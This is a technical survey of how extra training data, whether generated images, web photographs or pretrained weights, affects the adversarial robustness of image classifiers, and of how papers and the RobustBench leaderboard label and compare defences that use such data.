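Generated images also improve robustness on ImageNet, where networks usually receive photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images. In the best controlled test, the gain was three to five points. Adversarial training on about a billion web images has brought much larger gains, but those runs also used much larger networks. There is very little evidence for tasks other than image classification.

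### ImageNet with generated images

Huang and colleagues trained two networks on ImageNet with and without 4 million extra images generated by LightningDiT, a diffusion model. The networks were ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and both started from DINOv3 weights. The table shows averages over three runs. Robust accuracy was measured under AutoAttack with ImageNet's usual perturbation limit of 4/255.

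| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.91% | 49.40% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% | 54.34% |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% | 54.88% |

Generated images raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by 4.9 and 3.3 points, while repeated runs varied by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, a million generated images added about nine points, but that was 20 for each original image. ImageNet has 1.28 million photographs, so 4 million generated images are only about three per original. With two to four generated images per original, WRN-28-10 gained 4.5 to 5.5 points on CIFAR-10, close to the ImageNet result. The smaller gain on ImageNet may therefore come from having fewer generated images per original, not from the size of the photographs.

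The pretrained weights mattered at least as much as the generated images. When Huang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 from random weights, it reached 48.06%. With DINOv3 weights and no generated images, it reached 51.62%, so the weights added at least 3.6 points. DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images, so this is another way unlabelled data can help. The ImageNet experiment therefore measures what generated images add for a network that has already benefited from a lot of outside data.

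### Adversarial training on a billion web images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on much larger collections of real images. They used four datasets: ImageNet, a larger labelled version with 13 million images, and two collections of captioned web images. The larger web collection, DataComp-1B, has about 1.3 billion images, which its creators filtered from 12.8 billion.

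Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the training loss has to use the captions. A text encoder from a CLIP model, which learned to match images with descriptions, turns each caption into a list of numbers *t*. The network in training turns each attacked image into a list *h* of the same length. For image *i* in a batch, the loss is

$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(h_i^\top t_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h_i^\top t_j/\tau)}$$

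where *τ* is a number that sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is low when the image matches its own caption much better than the other captions in the batch. The attacker perturbs the image to make it match the wrong caption, and training adjusts the image network to resist this while the text encoder stays fixed. (The full loss also has a term that matches each caption to the images.) A caption is a form of supervision, so this is not learning from unlabelled data in the strict sense, but nobody had to label the images for the task.

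Adversarial training on this scale would normally take too much computation, so the AdvXL framework does most of its training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then finishes with a short period on full-size images with a three-step attack. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, shrinking the images to 112 by 112 pixels saved about three quarters of the computation and lowered robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%. Using a three-step attack from the beginning doubled the computation and brought no improvement.

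The largest AdvXL network has a billion weights and was trained on DataComp-1B. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. Its clean accuracy is 83.9%, according to the published model list. Adversarial training therefore still works at this scale. The largest networks in earlier work had about 200 million weights, so the network grew fivefold while the data grew a thousandfold. Because both grew, we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from the extra images.

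Later work suggests that this level of robustness doesn't require a billion web images. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% on ImageNet with generated images. They describe earlier attempts to use such images on ImageNet as only slightly successful. They found that the training loss could oscillate and lead to overfitting, and they developed ways to limit this. They credit both generated data and larger models, so their result also doesn't isolate the effect of data. Its half-point lead over AdvXL is too small to matter, because RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points at this level of accuracy.

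Zimmerli and colleagues provide some evidence on the effect of data alone, although their attacks were visible changes such as coloured patterns, blur and pasted objects. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on larger datasets were almost always more robust. But DINOv2 was slightly more robust than the best SigLIP models, which were trained on about 155 times as many images.

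### Vision transformers and generated data

Most of the CIFAR-10 results come from Wide ResNets. Vision transformers used to do worse on small datasets, but Wu, Song and colleagues reversed this in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by training them on the 50 million EDM images that Wang and Pang's group released in 2023. On CIFAR-100, their ViT-L/2 reached 44.07% robust accuracy, compared with 42.67% for a WRN-70-16 trained on the same number of generated images.

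This compares architectures, because both networks used generated data. It also favours the transformer, which trained for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000. With equal training, the smaller ViT-B/2 reached 42.74%, practically the same as WRN-70-16, and it has less than a third as many weights.

Another experiment in the same paper does test the effect of generated data. Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images and measured robust accuracy under a 40-step attack.

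| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Robust accuracy rose by 16.9 points, but part of this gain came from reduced overfitting. Wu, Song and colleagues always used the network from the end of training, and early stopping would probably have improved the result in the first row. For WRN-28-10, generated images added 19 points at the end of training but only 10 at the best epoch.

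Clean accuracy also rose by about 17 points. The transformer had evidently not learned the ten classes well from 50,000 photographs, so the generated images made up for a general shortage of data as well as the shortage specific to robust training.

With longer training, transformers also overtook the most robust Wide ResNet. ViT-L/2 reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 epochs, compared with 73.71% for the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues. Both networks processed about 500 million images during training. The transformer has fewer weights and was trained on fewer generated images, which were of slightly lower quality. The scaling law for Wide ResNets therefore does not set a limit for other architectures trained on similar data.

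### Attacks that the network did not train against

A network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations may still be vulnerable to other kinds. Huang and colleagues tested such networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 0.5, which can change a few colour values a lot if the total change stays small.

| Network | Generated images | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 62.28% |
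| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.00% |

Between the first and third rows, robust accuracy rises by 12.0 points under the ℓ∞ attack and 8.0 under the ℓ2 attack, so about two thirds of the gain carries over. But WRN-70-16 with 50 million images is 3.4 points better than WRN-28-10 with 20 million under the ℓ∞ attack and half a point worse under the ℓ2 attack. Gains against the attack used in training can therefore stop carrying over to other attacks. Training WRN-70-16 directly against ℓ2 perturbations, with 50 million generated images, raises its robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack by 15 points, to 84.86%.

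The ImageNet results are mixed. Under an ℓ2 attack with a limit of 2, generated images raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-B from 40.01% to 43.54%, but lowered that of ViT-B/16 from 53.26% to 50.75%. The three ViT-B/16 runs with generated images varied by about a point, so the 2.5-point drop is probably real. When Huang and colleagues also aligned ViT-B/16's representations with those of the diffusion model, its robust accuracy rose to 55.81%, above the original 53.26%.

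AdvXL's gains carried over more fully. Its largest network was trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, but it reached 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes. These scores beat the best earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by 14.2 and 12.9 points. A larger network or more varied photographs could explain the improvement, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

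Even when changes to an image are visible, a network that is robust to one kind may not be robust to another. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet pictures, half of them overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks learned to handle patterns of a new shape, but not patterns in new colours. Extra data would help here only if it included the right kinds of alteration.

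### Certified defences

Certified defences, whose guarantees don't depend on the strength of an attack, also benefit from extra images, both real and generated. This is good evidence that extra data improves robustness itself and not just resistance to particular attacks.

Huang and colleagues note, however, that certified defences often make the classifier much slower to run or leave it less robust in practice than adversarial training does, especially adversarial training with generated images. The detailed results on how certified accuracy grows with data also come mostly from CIFAR-10, so they provide little evidence about larger photographs.

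### Networks trained only on generated images

Training on generated images does not by itself make a network robust. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) compared "synthetic clones", networks that other researchers had trained only on images from text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, with networks trained on real photographs. None of these networks had been adversarially trained. The attack used 20 steps with a limit of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet limit.

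| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | real | 80.12% | 16.71% |
| ResNet-50 | generated | 42.89% | 1.27% |
| ViT-B | real | 76.78% | 20.45% |
| ViT-B | generated | 50.96% | 5.06% |
| CLIP | real | 68.27% | 6.31% |
| CLIP | generated | 55.11% | 2.02% |

The clones were also less accurate on unaltered images, but that explains only part of the difference. Under attack, the ResNet-50 trained on real images kept 21% of its clean accuracy, while its clone kept 3%. The clones were also less robust to ordinary noise and blur. Singh and colleagues suggest that real photographs already contain such flaws, whereas generated images are too clean to prepare a network for them.

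The real-image networks came from a public library and had different training settings, which could account for some of the gap. The CLIP models allow a closer comparison. Under a one-step attack, a model trained on 371 million real images kept 12% of its accuracy, and one trained on the same number of generated images kept 4%. A model trained on a mixture of both, again totalling 371 million images, also kept 12%. Mixing in real images therefore removed the disadvantage of generated images, but the resulting model was no more robust than the one trained only on real images.

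These results seem to conflict with those from adversarial training, where generated images alone work nearly as well as a mixture. In the experiment by Wu, Song and colleagues, leaving out all the original images lowered the transformer's score by just 0.2 points, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% without any originals.

Two differences probably explain the contrast. Adversarial training itself makes the network resist perturbations, so the robustness doesn't have to come from the images. The CIFAR-10 generators were also trained on the benchmark's own photographs, while Stable Diffusion had to produce ImageNet classes from text prompts. The ResNet-50 clone's low clean accuracy suggests that its training images matched ImageNet poorly. With 16 million images, using prompts that included captions instead of class names alone raised the ViT-B clone's clean accuracy from 51% to 60%,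 but in both cases the clone kept about 17% of its accuracy under a one-step attack.

### Chest X-rays and object detection

In their chest X-ray test, Ghosh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish COVID-19 patients from people without the disease. They had 852 labelled X-rays, half of them positive, and took unlabelled ones from a separate collection of 5,910. The perturbation limit was 0.1, about three times the CIFAR-10 limit.

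Using a selected tenth of the extra X-rays gave 56% robust accuracy, and using all of them gave only 58%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so even the best network did only slightly better. The test set was so small that each figure has a standard error of nearly four points. Ghosh and colleagues do not report a result without extra X-rays, so the experiment can't show that unlabelled data helped.

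Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, used unlabelled data differently. They froze a diffusion model trained without labels and trained only a small classifier on its internal representations, with no adversarial training. On ImageNet, one such classifier had 61.9% clean accuracy and 46.3% under a ten-step attack. They also built an object detector, which has to locate objects as well as name them. Its score fell from 59.2 to between 36 and 44 under three kinds of attack.

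The robustness figures are probably much too high. The method adds random noise to every image before classifying it, so an attack may follow a gradient that is wrong for the next random draw. A CIFAR-10 classifier scored 33.4% under a single gradient attack but 46.0% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack includes that attack and so should be at least as hard to resist. When Huang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. The detector uses the same kind of noisy features, so its scores need the same check.

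### Vision-language and language models

Controlled tests of extra unlabelled data are rare for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and seem to be missing for language models. Vision-language models can be trained for robustness without labels. FARE, for example, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder to keep its representation of an image stable under attack, much as the stability term in TRADES does for a classifier's predictions. But this doesn't show that adding more unlabelled images improves robustness. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also argues that FARE's training is not ideal because it ignores text, which real attacks on these models often exploit.

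*AdPO* (2025), another defence for vision-language models, trains on ImageNet "for a fair comparison" with FARE and similar methods, so its results can't show what more images would add. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) instead trains a CLIP model adversarially on the much larger DataComp-1B, using original and generated captions in equal parts. It then continues adversarial training while teaching a vision-language model to follow instructions. Testing the value of the extra images would require running the same procedure on a small and a large part of DataComp-1B, with the same network and number of training steps.

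## How do papers and leaderboards treat extra data?

Researchers who propose a new defence usually compare it with defences trained on the same data, most often the original training set alone. Some leave out every defence that used extra data, some put those defences in a separate table, and others keep them in the main table and mark them with a symbol. They also disagree about what counts as extra. The RobustBench leaderboard, which several of their papers use to find defences for comparison, counts half a million unlabelled photographs as extra data but not 300 million generated images.

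### Leaving rivals out, separating them or marking them

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, apply the strictest rule: "The defense methods that use extra data are not compared for fairness." Their own defence uses adversarial purification, which cleans each image before the classifier receives it. A filter blurs away much of the perturbation, then a ready-made diffusion model for sharpening images restores the lost detail. This model supplies what they call "prior knowledge from clean datasets". Their rule excludes a classifier trained on outside photographs, but a defence may still benefit from the images its diffusion model was trained on.

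*InfoAT* (2022), which proposes a training method based on information theory, reports results with and without extra data in separate tables, so methods that use extra data are compared only with each other. The main comparison, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, uses WRN-34-10. The second table adds 500,000 unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images and compares the new method with robust self-training, UAT++ and MART, another adversarial training method, on WRN-28-10. The new method also came first in this comparison, with 65.4% accuracy under a 20-step attack.

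*Divide and Conquer* (2025) and *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) instead list all methods in one table, with a dagger beside those that require extra data. One marked row in *Divide and Conquer* has a clean accuracy of 91.10%, the figure for the WRN-70-16 that Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained with external images in 2020. Readers can tell from the dagger that the comparison is unequal, but not how many extra images the method used or where they came from.

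*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) marks methods that use extra data with an asterisk and aims to make its comparison "as fair as possible", mostly through its choice of rival methods and attacks. Adversarially trained networks are trained on PGD attacks, so testing them with PGD would overstate their robustness, and the paper uses AutoAttack for them. Fairness in this field can thus refer to the test as well as the training data.

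*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) has an "extra data" column for the pictures that Carmon and colleagues selected, and uses a dagger to mark methods that trained on generated images. The paper describes its best results as generally on par with the state of the art "without using extra data", but its results with WRN-28-10 fall short. It attributes this to the network overfitting CIFAR-10's limited data, a problem that rival methods reduce by adding generated images. The "extra data" column does not show that they used these images.

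Huang and colleagues compare methods at several amounts of generated data, from none to 50 million images, so readers can see whether a method still helps once data is plentiful. They note that some methods meant to reduce robust overfitting reportedly trade clean accuracy for robustness when training includes generated images.

### How "with" and "without" became separate classes

Before RobustBench, the AutoAttack project kept its own list of tested defences. It put a double dagger beside models that used additional data. Its examples of additional data were unlabelled data and pretraining, and did not include generated images.

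In 2020, Gowal, Qin and colleagues reported results for WRN-70-16 with and without external images. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues listed the top five RobustBench entries with external data and the top five without it, and these two results led the lists. The fifth-best entry with external data had a robust accuracy of 59.64%, 2.5 points higher than the best entry without it, so a single ranking would have put all five entries with external data first.

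The sentence introducing that list uses the term "additional" data, but the headings use "external" data. The difference matters for generated images, which are additional but arguably not external. Gowal and colleagues stressed that their generators were "trained solely on the original training set", so their networks could compete in the class without external data. Their best result was nine points above the best entry they had listed in that class.

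### What RobustBench requires

Croce and colleagues accept a defence only if it meets three conditions, which are meant to keep the robustness test reliable:

- Small changes to the input must generally change the classifier's output, because otherwise a gradient attack has nothing to follow.
- The classifier must give the same output every time it receives the same image.
- It must not solve an optimisation problem for each image at test time, since this makes gradients very hard or expensive to compute.

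Diffusion-based purification usually adds random noise to the image, which violates the second condition. This helps explain why purification papers build their own comparison tables and take the adversarially trained models in them from RobustBench.

A new entry also needs a public paper and the trained weights, though the weights may stay private. Croce and colleagues can list an entry temporarily without its weights, but they label it "unverified" and may remove it later. None of these rules limits the amount of training data, the size of the network or the length of training. The leaderboard has a column for the architecture and footnotes for some other differences, such as a compressed network or a slightly smaller perturbation limit.

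Extra data has its own column, and Croce and colleagues note that the data in question is often the set from Carmon and colleagues.

The column relies on what submitters report about their own networks. According to the instructions from Croce and colleagues, RobustBench's software measures clean and robust accuracy and writes both to a file, and the submitter fills in the other fields by hand. One of these, "additional_data", can only be true or false. The example file has no field for the number of images, their source or the computation used, and the instructions do not specify whether generated images or pretrained weights count as additional data. The maintainers can repeat the robustness test with the submitted weights, but they cannot tell from the weights what data the network was trained on.

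### Generated images do not count

As of April 2026, the first row of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table is the WRN-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues. Its footnote reads "It uses additional 300M synthetic images in training", yet it has a cross in the "extra data" column. The network by Carmon and colleagues, trained with 500,000 unlabelled photographs, has a tick in that column.

This is a long-standing practice. The published RobustBench paper lists a network trained with a million generated images in third place and marks it with a cross. An earlier copy of the table, which security researcher Nicholas Carlini uses in a test question for language models on his website, has the same pattern of ticks and crosses.

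The 98 defences in the CIFAR-10 table fall into four groups:

| "Extra data" column | Footnote mentions generated images | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| tick | yes | 2 |
| tick | no | 24 |
| cross | yes | 22 |
| cross | no | 50 |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, also puts the share of networks that use additional data at 26.5% (26 of 98). The share would be 49% if generated images counted as additional data.

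Removing every entry with a tick leaves 72, and the top 19 of these used generated images. The best network that used neither external nor generated data ranks 20th of the 72 and 38th in the full table. The top ten entries in the full table all depend on generated images, either directly or because they build on a network trained with them.

The list of downloadable models in RobustBench's instructions has neither the "extra data" column nor the footnotes. The only hints about training data are in some model names, such as "extra" for external images and "ddpm_100m" for 100 million DDPM images. Someone choosing from that list could easily compare models with very different training sets without noticing.

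### The best entry in each class

Separating generated from external images gives three classes. The best CIFAR-10 entry with neither comes from *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024).

| Extra images | Best entry | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* | WRN-34-20 | 86.10% | 58.09% |
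| external | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| generated | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Four other ticked entries score above 66.56%, but all four build on networks trained with generated images, so they don't belong in the external class. The 66.56% comes from combining AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, while AutoAttack alone gives 66.58%.

The 15.6-point gap between the first and last rows overstates the effect of data, because the networks also differ in architecture, training length and method. In the earlier comparison that kept the architecture at WRN-70-16, the gain with 50 million generated images was 13.6 points, but the training length still differed.

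Network size alone cannot explain the gap, though. A PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images has 58.50% robust accuracy, slightly more than the best entry without extra images, which uses a far larger network. A WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images reaches 67.73%. Among entries without extra images, larger networks have no clear advantage. The best WRN-70-16 has 57.61%, while a smaller WRN-34-10 has 58.04%.

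The classes also differ in how much they have improved. The best result without extra images rose less than a point, from 57.14% in 2020 to 58.09% in 2024. With external images, it rose from 65.87% in 2020 to 66.56% in 2021 and has not improved since. With generated images, it rose nine points, from 64.58% in March 2021 to 73.71% in 2024. A researcher who follows only results without extra images would conclude that the field has almost stopped improving.

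The three categories rank in the same order on CIFAR-100. RobustBench lists a best robust accuracy of 32.52% without extra images, 36.88% with external images and 42.66% with generated ones. The first result comes from a WRN-34-10 and the other two from WRN-70-16 networks, so the architectures differ here as well.

The leaderboard is also out of date. In July 2026, Bunzel found that it still had 98 CIFAR-10 entries, none published after 2024. The April table did not include the vision transformer by Wu, Song and colleagues, which reached 74.97% with generated images.

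### Pretrained weights and combined networks

Models pretrained on outside images usually have a tick. The network that Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet has one, as do three XCiT vision transformers that started from ImageNet weights. An entry from *Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning* (2020) has a cross instead. The cross would be consistent with these ticks if the entry's pretraining used only CIFAR-10 images, but the only detail in the footnote is that the entry combines three models.

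The tick is harder to interpret for ensembles. MixedNUTS and Adaptive Smoothing each combine a robust WRN-70-16 with a ResNet-152 to improve clean accuracy. Both have a tick, and according to their footnotes, the robust network used 50 million generated images. Generated images do not get a tick elsewhere, so the likely reason is that the ResNet-152 was trained on outside data, but the footnotes do not explain this.

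There is no consistent rule for networks built on other entries. One entry adds a new component to a network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with external images, and both the original and the modified version have a tick. *MeanSparse* (2024) modifies networks only after adversarial training, by suppressing small variations in their internal features, which is no reason to count the training data differently. Yet both of its CIFAR-10 entries have a tick, while the original networks, trained with 300 million and 50 million generated images, have crosses. On CIFAR-100, its modified version of Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 also has a tick, while the original has a cross.

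### Borrowed generators

The footnotes give the number of generated images but not the generator or its training data. This omission could hide a large advantage. In Wang and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiment, images from a generator trained on ImageNet helped about five times as much as images from one trained on TinyImageNet itself. RobustBench has no TinyImageNet table, but in its current format, networks trained with either set of images could have a cross and the same footnote, "additional 1M synthetic images".

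Extra-data labels can also be wrong on leaderboards for clean accuracy. Bunzel calculated clean-accuracy figures from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results, once for all models and once for those listed without extra data. The second set should be fairer to robust networks trained only on the original images, but the best accuracy is identical in both sets for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet it is 91.0%, which Bunzel attributes to CoCa, a model pretrained on billions of outside images. The list without extra data therefore seems to include a model that used far more of it than any network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table.

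## Should comparisons hold training data fixed?

Whether a comparison should hold training data fixed depends on its purpose. The data should be the same when the goal is to find the better of two training losses. In *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023) reached 57.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a new loss and only the original training set. Wang and colleagues reached 67.31% with the older TRADES loss and 20 million generated images. That ten-point gap can't be used to compare the losses, because the training data also differed. When Cui and colleagues also trained with 20 million generated images, their loss came out slightly ahead, averaging 67.75% over three runs (their network on RobustBench scores 67.73%). But for someone who just needs a robust classifier, the ten points from the images matter far more than the choice of loss.

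### What a comparison can answer

People compare defences to answer at least three different questions, and each question calls for a different rule:

| Question | What to hold equal | What to leave free |
|---|---|---|
| Which algorithm is better? | images, labels, network, computing budget and tuning effort | the loss or other technique under test |
| Which recipe is better? | labels, permitted sources of images and computing budget | how to find, generate, select and use images, and the choice of network |
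| How robust can a model be made? | the test and the perturbation limit | everything else, if researchers disclose it and keep test images out of training |

A comparison of algorithms requires equal data, whether that is 50,000 images each or 50 million. If the comparison is between training recipes, obtaining the images is part of the method, so fixing the training set would remove some of what the comparison is supposed to measure.

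RobustBench has to serve more than one of these purposes. Croce and colleagues want the leaderboard to "clearly identify the most successful ideas in training robust models", which requires comparing algorithms or recipes. They also offer networks for download, and people who use those mainly need to know how robust each network is. Croce and colleagues suggest searching the leaderboard by architecture to compare methods that use the same network. This helps, but two entries with the same architecture can still differ in training data and length of training.

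Papers usually appeal to fairness without explaining why it requires equal data. Most of the arguments below are therefore reconstructions, and the rest are credited to named researchers.

### Arguments for fixing the data

The main argument for holding training data fixed is that a paper proposing a new method needs to show that the method caused the improvement. Extra data can add ten points to a defence, while a new loss often adds about one. If the new method is also trained on more data than its rivals, the comparison doesn't show how much the method itself contributed.

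This is a good argument for equal data, but not for using only the original training set. Cui and colleagues compared their loss with its rival on equal data by running Wang and colleagues' published code and replacing only the loss. Equal data is also not enough to show what caused an improvement, because the amount of training can differ. Wang and colleagues call their comparison with networks trained without generated data fair because an epoch takes the same time in both cases. That holds if the number of epochs and the batch size are also equal, as in their experiments on the amount of data. But in their main results, the best WRN-28-10 trained for 2,400 epochs, while the networks without generated data trained for 110 to 200.

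A second argument for holding training data fixed is that small research groups can't afford to train on 100 million images. If only results from such runs count, the ranking will reflect budgets rather than the quality of the methods.

The concern is reasonable, but limiting the data doesn't limit the computation. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with a million generated images for 400 epochs and reached 63.35% robust accuracy. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula for training compute, this takes about four times as much computation as a 100-epoch run without extra data. Training a WRN-70-16 for 200 epochs on the original images alone takes nearly four times as much computation as Wang and colleagues' run, and the best-known one reached only 57.14%. The fixed-data convention allows this larger network but excludes the more robust one that took less computation. These figures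 leave out the computation needed to make the images, but other groups can download the ones that Wang and colleagues released. A limit on computation would protect small groups more directly.

Outside images may also overlap with the test set. Near-copies of test images inflated the early results of Uesato and colleagues by about 0.5 to 2 points, which can be as much as a new method adds. Excluding outside images removes this risk, but so does careful filtering. For *DATACOMP*, a benchmark for building datasets of captioned web images, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) ran a near-duplicate detector over 16.8 billion images and removed the roughly 3% that it flagged as too similar to test images. They also kept three test sets secret for the first year. The usual convention does not prevent the related problem that Pan and colleagues describe, because it allows generated images that closely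 resemble test images.

Finally, Wang and colleagues point out that external data, "even if unlabeled, are not always available". In medical imaging, for example, images are expensive to collect as well as to label. 80 Million Tiny Images has also been withdrawn, and a new method can't compete properly with older ones if its developers can't obtain the same photographs. Results on the original training set are useful in both situations, which is a reason to report them alongside results that use extra data, rather than instead of them. Researchers can also use generated images, which need no outside source.

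### Arguments against fixing the data

The argument against holding training data fixed is that the research aims to make models that resist attack, and people who build image classifiers can often get unlabelled pictures easily. Deng and colleagues, for instance, collected half a million from a search engine within hours. A comparison that forbids such pictures measures how well methods work under a shortage that many users don't have.

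A defender of the convention could reply that nobody needs a classifier for CIFAR-10 itself. The benchmark is useful for finding methods that also work elsewhere, and experiments on a small, fixed training set take little compute and are easy to repeat. This reply works only if the methods that perform best with 50,000 images also tend to perform best with more, which experiments would need to test.

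Another objection is that exclusion hides one of the most effective known ways to improve robustness. With 50 million generated images, WRN-70-16 gained 13.6 points on CIFAR-10. Without extra data, a new loss from Cui and colleagues beat the best earlier method in their comparison by 0.92 points. Someone who read only tables restricted to the original training set would learn about the loss but not the generated images. Separate tables for defences that use extra data largely solve this problem, but Dai and colleagues leave those defences out entirely.

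Results with extra data can't replace comparisons of algorithms trained on the same data. Bartoldson and colleagues hold the record for Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 thanks to 300 million generated images, yet they conclude that further progress requires better algorithms and architectures. Finding them requires tests that separate the effect of an algorithm from the effect of data.

The third objection is to the usual form of the rule, which bars unlabelled photographs but allows generated images. A principled defence of this distinction is that a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 brings in no new photographs, so anyone with the benchmark could in principle repeat the whole procedure. The rule would then bar all information from outside the benchmark.

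In practice, the rule doesn't reliably control what information goes into training, because a generator may have learned from outside photographs. On TinyImageNet, Gowal and colleagues had reached 26.66% with images from a generator trained on ImageNet. "To ensure a fair comparison", Wang and colleagues also used a generator trained on ImageNet, and they reached 31.30%. This was a reasonable way to compare the two generators, since both had the same outside data. But the same table includes a network trained without generated images, which had no access to ImageNet, directly or indirectly, so comparisons with that network are not fair in the same sense.

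The rule doesn't limit computation either. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with 500,000 photographs, processing about 20 million images, counting repeats. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture with 50 million generated images and processed about 100 million, which took about five times as much computation. Yet the rule excludes the first network and accepts the second. A rule about outside information would have to exclude borrowed generators and pretrained weights, and a rule about computation would have to limit it directly.

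### A loss tested with and without extra data

Experiments on the original training set would be enough to compare algorithms if extra data never changed which method performed best. Cui and colleagues' loss is a good test case because they tried it on two datasets, with and without generated images.

They started from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the stability term of TRADES. For a clean image *x* and its attacked version *x′*, they proved that its gradient is the same as that of two simpler losses added together:

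$$\frac{a}{4}\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\,\big(\Delta_{jk}(x)-\Delta_{jk}(x')\big)^2 \;-\; b\sum_j p_j(x)\log p_j(x')$$

Here *p*ⱼ is the probability the network gives to class *j*, and Δⱼₖ is the difference between its raw scores for classes *j* and *k*. The match holds when *a* and *b* are both 1 and the training step treats certain quantities, including the weights *w*ⱼₖ, as constants. The first part compares the two predictions one pair of classes at a time, and the second compares them as a whole.

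In the ordinary KL loss, the weight of a pair of classes is the product of their probabilities, *w*ⱼₖ = *p*ⱼ*p*ₖ. This is a problem when the network misclassifies an image. If it rates a picture of a cat as 70% dog, 20% cat and 10% deer, the dog–deer pair has a weight of 0.07 and the cat–deer pair only 0.02, so training emphasizes the wrong class over the right one. Cui and colleagues instead calculate the weights from the average probabilities for all images of the true class. If cat images average 80% cat, 15% dog and 5% deer, the cat–deer weight rises to 0.04 and the dog–deer weight falls below 0.01.

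On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement comes from using class averages. Robust accuracy was 30.29% with the baseline's ordinary KL loss and 30.20% with the rewritten but equivalent loss. It rose to 30.42% when the first part of the loss could adjust both predictions, not just the clean one, and to 31.91% with class averages. With 50 million generated images, however, the new loss reached 39.18%, only 0.35 points more than Wang and colleagues' 38.83%.

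On CIFAR-10, the lead fell from 0.92 points to 0.44 with 20 million generated images. The smaller lead is a more reliable measure of what the loss contributes, because the loss is the only difference between the methods in that comparison. The 0.92-point lead is over adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Cui and colleagues also use AWP, but they combine it with a perturbation limit that grows during training, so the two methods differ in more than the loss.

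Some shrinkage is unsurprising because the better networks make fewer errors to begin with. But the share of the baseline's errors removed also fell, from 2.3% to 0.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 2.1% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10. One possible explanation is that class averages protect training from misleading individual images, which may do less harm when there are millions of others.

The new loss therefore kept its lead in both cases, but the lead became small. When Wang and colleagues repeated one training run five times in a similar setting, the results varied by about 0.12 points, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the 0.44-point lead on CIFAR-10. It is less certain that the lead would hold on other test images, because with 10,000 test images each robust accuracy has a standard error of nearly half a point, although testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison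 somewhat more precise. The new loss also had slightly lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 92.16% against 92.44%.

### Which training techniques stop helping?

Other techniques are more sensitive to the amount of data. The next table shows how many points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack each change adds or removes:

| Change to training | Without extra data | With extra data | Extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
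| new KL loss, CIFAR-10 | +0.92 | +0.44 | 20 million generated |
| new KL loss, CIFAR-100 | +1.62 | +0.35 | 50 million generated |
| AWP | +3.09 | +0.51 | external |
| AutoAugment | +0.53 | −0.49 | 1 million generated |
| stopping at the best epoch | +9.68 | −0.15 | 20 million generated |
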